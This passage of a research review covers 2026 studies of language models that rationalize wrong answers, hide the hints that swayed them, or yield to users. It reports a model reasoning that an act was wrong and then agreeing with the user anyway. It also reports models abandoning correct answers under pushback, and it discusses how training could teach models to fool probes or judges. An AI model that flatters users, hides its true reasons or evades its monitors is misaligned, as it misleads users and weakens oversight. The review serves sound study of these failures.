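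They tested it on new sets of questions and on eight kinds of bias that weren't in the training data. Most rows of the table show how many percentage points more often the model gave the wrong answer because of the bias. The "Are you sure?" row shows how often the model changed a correct answer. The control had the same amount of training on questions without hints.

| Test | Before | Control | Consistency training |
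|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests a wrong answer | 23 | 16 | 3 |
| Wrong answer planted in the model's turn | 33 | 32 | 25 |
| "Are you sure?" | 50 | 39 | 17 |
| Average of the eight new biases | 43 | 38 | 27 |

The first row is the 86% reduction in the abstract, and the last is the 37% reduction. The second row matters most here, because the researchers put a wrong answer in the model's own turn and had the model explain it. Training reduced the effect, but three-quarters of it remained, so learning to ignore a user's suggestion didn't teach the model much about doubting its own answer.

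This is still one of the more encouraging results, because the model dropped a few more planted mistakes and kept many more correct answers (middle two rows). In a sample of exam questions, the share of responses that argued coherently for the biased answer fell from 27.2% to 15.1%. Training made the hints affect the model less but didn't make it more open about them, since it hardly ever mentioned them before or after. Accuracy without hints fell from 62.9% to 61.5%, about the same as in the control.

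Because the suggestions were random, ignoring them was always the right policy. Real users who suggest an answer often know something.

### Rewarding reasons that predict the answer

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, took nearly the opposite approach. They let the model follow hints and trained it to say so. Their main experiments used gpt-oss-120b and about 1,000 training questions from each of several datasets, and the method has four steps:

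1. The model answers a question with a cue, such as a professor's opinion, and the same question without it.
2. A second model, the simulator, reads the reasoning from the version with the cue and predicts the answer to the version without it.
3. If the prediction is wrong, the model rewrites its own reasoning to state the cue's influence, with up to ten attempts to get the simulator to predict correctly.
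4. Training makes the reasoning that led to a correct prediction more likely and the misleading reasoning less likely.

A model could game a simpler reward by blaming the cue every time. So the researchers scored the results with a measure that also counts false alarms:

$$\text{G-mean} = \sqrt{\text{recall} \times (1 - \text{false alarm rate})}$$

Recall is the share of cue-driven answers that the simulator recognized as such. On questions about whether one sentence follows from another, recall rose from 12% to 87% while false alarms stayed below 3%. G-mean rose by 31 to 48 points across four datasets. The abstract reports a gain of "35 accuracy points", but that figure is also a G-mean. These gains are large, and much larger than those from asking models to be faithful.

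The gains mostly disappeared for broader changes to a question, such as asking for the least instead of the most. In these cases, accuracy at predicting the model's answers rose by only about two points, and on two of the four datasets the increase came from changes in the answers, not in the reasoning. The method also helped little with cues against an option, where the score rose from 53% to 57%, while Qwen3-235B's score for cues in favor of an option rose from 34% to 72%.

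This training improves honesty about a fairly specific kind of outside cue. Developers could probably adapt it to wrong first judgments by using the model's own first answer as the cue. The model would then have to state in its reasoning whether it would have answered differently without that first answer.

### Cutting what comes after the answer

Developers could train a model to stop writing once its answer is settled. Parekh and Goyal (2026) did this in *Drop the Act* with a method called ProFIL. They interrupted a model's reasoning after every step and made it answer. They call the first step that produced the correct answer the commitment point, and everything after it "theater". They then trained a probe to recognize theater from a model's activations, and froze the probe.

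During reinforcement learning, a separate frozen copy of the original model read each new response, and the probe scored that copy's activations. If the average score p̄ reached a threshold τ, the response earned nothing, even if its answer was right:

$$\tilde{r} = \begin{cases} r & \text{if } \bar{p} < \tau \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here *r* is the ordinary reward for a correct answer. The table compares ordinary training with the filtered version. The probe flagged whole responses, except in tool use, where it flagged blocks of planning.

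| Task | Flagged, ordinary | Flagged, filtered | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 0.6% | 0.0% | 77.8% | 83.0% |
| Programming | 26.7% | 7.6% | 21.4% | 18.3% |
| Tool use | 52.7% | 46.8% | 52.9% | 55.9% |
| Exam questions | 1.6% | 0.8% | 62.4% | 62.4% |

According to the abstract, theater fell by 11% to 100%. The 100% figure is a drop from three responses in 500 to none. Only the programming result is both large and clear. A length penalty also shortened the programming responses, but the probe then flagged more of them (37.4%), so the filter does more than favor short responses.

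For wrong first judgments, the definition of commitment is a bigger problem. A response that settles on a wrong answer has no commitment point under that definition, so the probe was not trained to recognize a model defending a mistake. The filter could even make matters worse, because the software has the correct answers during training but the model doesn't have them in use. A model that has learned to stop as soon as it has an answer may also stop checking its wrong ones. The fall in programming accuracy would fit this, but it amounts to four problems out of 131, and the filtered model was ahead on a different measure earlier in training (37% to 30%).

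ProFIL therefore mainly shortens the text and improves its appearance. This is somewhat useful, since it spares readers thousands of characters about a solved problem, but there is no evidence yet that it helps a model revise a wrong first judgment.

### Reasoning written with the answer in view

Models learn some rationalization from training data that developers create. Developers often have good answers but no reasoning to go with them, so they show a model the question and the answer and have it write the steps in between. Another model then learns from those steps, although it will have to reason without seeing the answer.

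Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, measured how much such reasoning depends on the answer in three ways. The first is how many of the answer's distinctive words appear in the reasoning, leaving out words from the question. The second, trajectory anchoring, is how much seeing the answer reduces the model's uncertainty about each next token:

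$$A_{\text{traj}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[H(\,\cdot \mid Q, R_{<t}) - H(\,\cdot \mid Q, A, R_{<t})\Big]$$

*H* is the entropy of the model's predictions, which is higher when they are less certain. *Q* is the question, *A* the answer, *T* the number of tokens in the reasoning, and *R*₍<ₜ₎ the reasoning before token *t*. The third measure is how much the finished reasoning helps a model predict the answer. A low score isn't always good, because sound reasoning should make the answer more predictable.

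An obvious remedy is to tell the model not to reveal the answer until the end. The table compares this instruction with no instruction and with the researchers' own method. Higher scores mean more dependence on the answer.

| Method | Shared words | Trajectory anchoring | Answer predictable from reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 41.9 | 47.5 | 52.3 |
| "Do not reveal the answer" | 40.2 | 52.5 | 50.6 |
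| Stronger warning | 40.5 | 52.7 | 49.4 |
| Skeleton first | 30.3 | 33.3 | 40.8 |

The instruction hid a few of the answer's words but made the writing depend more on the answer. Peng and colleagues suggest that the model has to keep track of the answer to avoid it, much as people who try not to think of a white bear keep thinking of one. That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't show it. Text that talks around an answer may simply be hard to predict unless you know the answer.

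In the researchers' own method, the model first writes a skeleton, a list of steps tagged "plan", "infer", "evaluate", "backtrack" and so on. Each step has a short description that leaves out the values, such as "calculate the ratio" rather than "calculate 0.5". The model then follows the skeleton to write the full reasoning. It can still see the answer at both stages, so when the skeleton calls for backtracking, the model has to write as if it were changing its mind. In a stronger version, the researchers first trained a model to write in this format and then used its output as training data.

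The researchers trained models on 100,000 questions with each kind of reasoning. On competition mathematics, Qwen3-8B scored 70.0% with no extra training, 33.3% after training on the uninstructed reasoning, and 44.2% after training on the stronger skeleton version. Even with the best remedy, the model scored 25.8 percentage points lower than it did without the extra training. The researchers attribute much of the drop to rationalized reasoning, but the training questions also included little competition mathematics.

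A smaller test on open-ended questions allows a cleaner comparison. Training on ordinary reasoning, written without the answer, gave a score of 45.2. Training on reasoning written with the answer in view gave 44.0, and the stronger skeleton version gave 55.1. Seeing the answer lowered the score by about one point, while the skeletons raised it by eleven, so they must have helped in some way besides undoing the rationalization. None of these tests measured whether the trained models revise their own wrong answers.

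### Could training just hide the behavior?

A model rewarded for a clean probe reading or a judge's approval may learn to produce those while still justifying its wrong first judgments. The instruction not to reveal the answer shows how this could look, since it would have seemed a small success to anyone who counted only shared words.

Parekh and Goyal took precautions against this. Their probe reads a frozen copy of the original model, so the model in training can't evade the probe by rearranging its activations and has to change the text instead. They also interrupted the trained model's responses again to get fresh labels, and the old probe still separated theater from other reasoning perfectly, with an AUC of 1.000. This is reassuring, but the probe scored only 0.928 on held-out data before training, so the new cases were probably easier.

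Outside judges' ratings only partly matched the probe's results, which showed the clearest improvement in programming and almost nothing to fix in school mathematics. GPT-4.1 rated 49% of programming responses faithful after ordinary training and 73% after filtered training. But when a judge compared responses side by side, it rated the one from ordinary training more padded in only 57% of programming pairs, against 71% of mathematics pairs. The judge's ratings in mathematics therefore reflected something the probe didn't measure.

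Counterfactual Simulation Training is harder to game, because the model's text has to match its behavior when the cue is removed. With rewritten reasoning, G-mean also reached 81% on cues left out of training, so the model hadn't just memorized admissions for six particular cues. To be sure, a developer would still need to test with a measure that had no part in the reward.

### An honest reason for a wrong answer

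Training can make a model's stated reasons more truthful without changing its answer. In an example from Hase and Potts, a woman asks whether it was morally unacceptable to eat her husband's last donut after he had said he was saving it, and the prompt adds that the user thinks the answer is no. Before training, gpt-oss-120b answered no and described the matter as minor. After training, it wrote that eating the donut was inconsiderate and would normally count as unacceptable. It then added, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective", and again answered no.

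This isn't a failure by the researchers' standard, since they set out to make the reasoning match the model's behavior, whatever the model relies on. A reader of the second response also knows to discount the verdict. But the model now gives users a strange response, in which the argument contradicts the answer.

A model's honest explanation of its answer is more useful when it is used to correct the answer. If the reasoning shows that the answer follows the user's opinion, software could remove the opinion and ask again. If it shows that the model kept an answer because it had given it earlier, software could remove the earlier answer and ask again. Without this second step, a doctor or lawyer would still get the wrong advice, even though the explanation was honest.

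### Learning to give in

Training a model to revise its answers may teach it to yield to anyone who objects, and training it to hold firm may make it ignore good evidence. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, measured both effects in four small open models. When a model's first answer was right, a simulated user suggested a wrong one and asked if the model was sure. When the first answer was wrong, it received a reference note with evidence for the right one. Before any training, the models gave up 17% to 74% of their right answers and corrected 54% to 64% of their wrong ones, averaged over four sets of questions.

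The researchers then trained the models on pairs of responses, with one marked as better. One version of the training rewarded holding firm, another rewarded using evidence, and a third combined the two. On a fact-checking task, training Llama-3.1-8B to hold firm cut its yielding by 32.9 percentage points, but cut its correction of wrong answers by 53.7 points. On algebra problems, training it to use evidence raised corrections by 15.0 points and yielding by 11.7 points.

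Training can sometimes avoid the trade-off. On questions about obscure people and things, training the same model to hold firm reduced yielding by 41.9 points and increased corrections by 9.6 points. The combined training improved both in nine of 16 combinations of model and task. Qwen3-8B, which yielded least before training, did worst, and training it to hold firm made it yield more on all four tasks.

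Larger models show a similar link. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, compared how often models adopt an answer when a user suggests it and when a seemingly reliable source, such as a textbook, does. The suggestion was correct for half of the questions. Claude Opus 5 followed the user 21% of the time and the source 27%, while Claude Sonnet 5 followed the user 78% of the time and the source 98%. Opus 5 would therefore look better in a test that used only user suggestions, even though it also seldom follows reliable sources. Prompts against sycophancy lowered both rates.

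They also found that models followed a user's false claim about as often when told that only a private grader would see the answer. This suggests that these models weren't just trying to please someone, so a remedy that targets only approval-seeking could miss much of the problem.

How much a model can write before answering again also affects how well it corrects itself. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, told four small open models "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" and varied the length limit on their replies. On a broad exam-style test, with at most 96 tokens, Qwen3-4B corrected 12.3% of its wrong answers and gave up 8.4% of its right ones. With up to 1,024 tokens, it corrected 43.2% and gave up 13.6%. This fits the earlier effect of extended thinking. A test that allows only short replies can therefore make a model look much worse at correcting itself than it is.

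More room to reason won't always help. *Not One Belief* (2026), which studies short factual answers, found that empty challenges led models to abandon correct answers but not to fix wrong ones. A model can redo a calculation, but thinking longer probably won't supply a date it doesn't know. Lee's questions also had four options, so a model that switched at random from a wrong answer would pick the right one a third of the time.

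### A joint test

A fair test of any remedy has to count corrected mistakes and lost right answers together. Lee gives a simple formula for the net effect. If *a* is the share of first answers that are right, *c* the share of wrong answers that the model corrects, and *k* the share of right answers that it gives up, accuracy changes by

$$\Delta = (1-a)\,c - a\,k$$

Qwen3-4B gains 5.7 percentage points with long replies (0.34 × 0.432 − 0.66 × 0.136) and loses 1.3 points with short ones.

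But accuracy can't be the only score. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 70 right before anyone challenges it. These are four invented outcomes after the challenge:

| Model | Wrong answers corrected (of 30) | Right answers given up (of 70) | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 6 | 7 | 69 |
| Trained to hold firm | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Trained to revise | 18 | 21 | 67 |
| Really improved | 15 | 7 | 78 |

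The model that never changes an answer beats the untreated one, although it can no longer revise. Lee found almost the same result when steering Qwen3-4B. The rate at which the model abandoned right answers fell from 6.1% to 0%, but the rate at which it corrected wrong ones fell from 13.8% to 1.5%, and accuracy did not change. A remedy should count as successful only if it increases corrections without increasing the loss of right answers.

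To run the test, researchers would save a model's first answers, both right and wrong, and have the treated and untreated models continue from them. If each model continued from its own answers instead, a treated model with better first answers would have fewer mistakes left to correct, and those mistakes would be harder. Because the treated model might recognize that it hadn't written the saved answers, the researchers should also repeat the test with each model's fresh answers.

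Each saved answer would get four kinds of follow-up, in separate conversations:

- A neutral request to answer again, to show how often the answer changes by chance.
- An objection with no reason.
- Sound evidence for the correct answer.
- Weak or irrelevant evidence for a wrong answer.

The model should change a wrong answer when it gets the sound evidence, and keep a right answer through all four follow-ups. The neutral request and the empty objection also show whether it can find a mistake without help. The follow-ups shouldn't reveal whether the first answer was right. Jhaveri and colleagues revealed this by telling models about every mistake. Replies should be long enough for the model to finish its reasoning.

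The researchers would check the reasons separately. Whenever the model kept a wrong answer, they would ask it about its supporting claims in a new conversation, as Zhang and colleagues did with GPT-4's false factors. They would also hide the first answer in half of the runs, to see whether it influences the final answer and, if so, whether the reasoning mentions that influence. They could then tell when a remedy makes the model honest about its reasons but doesn't get it to revise its answer, as in the donut example.
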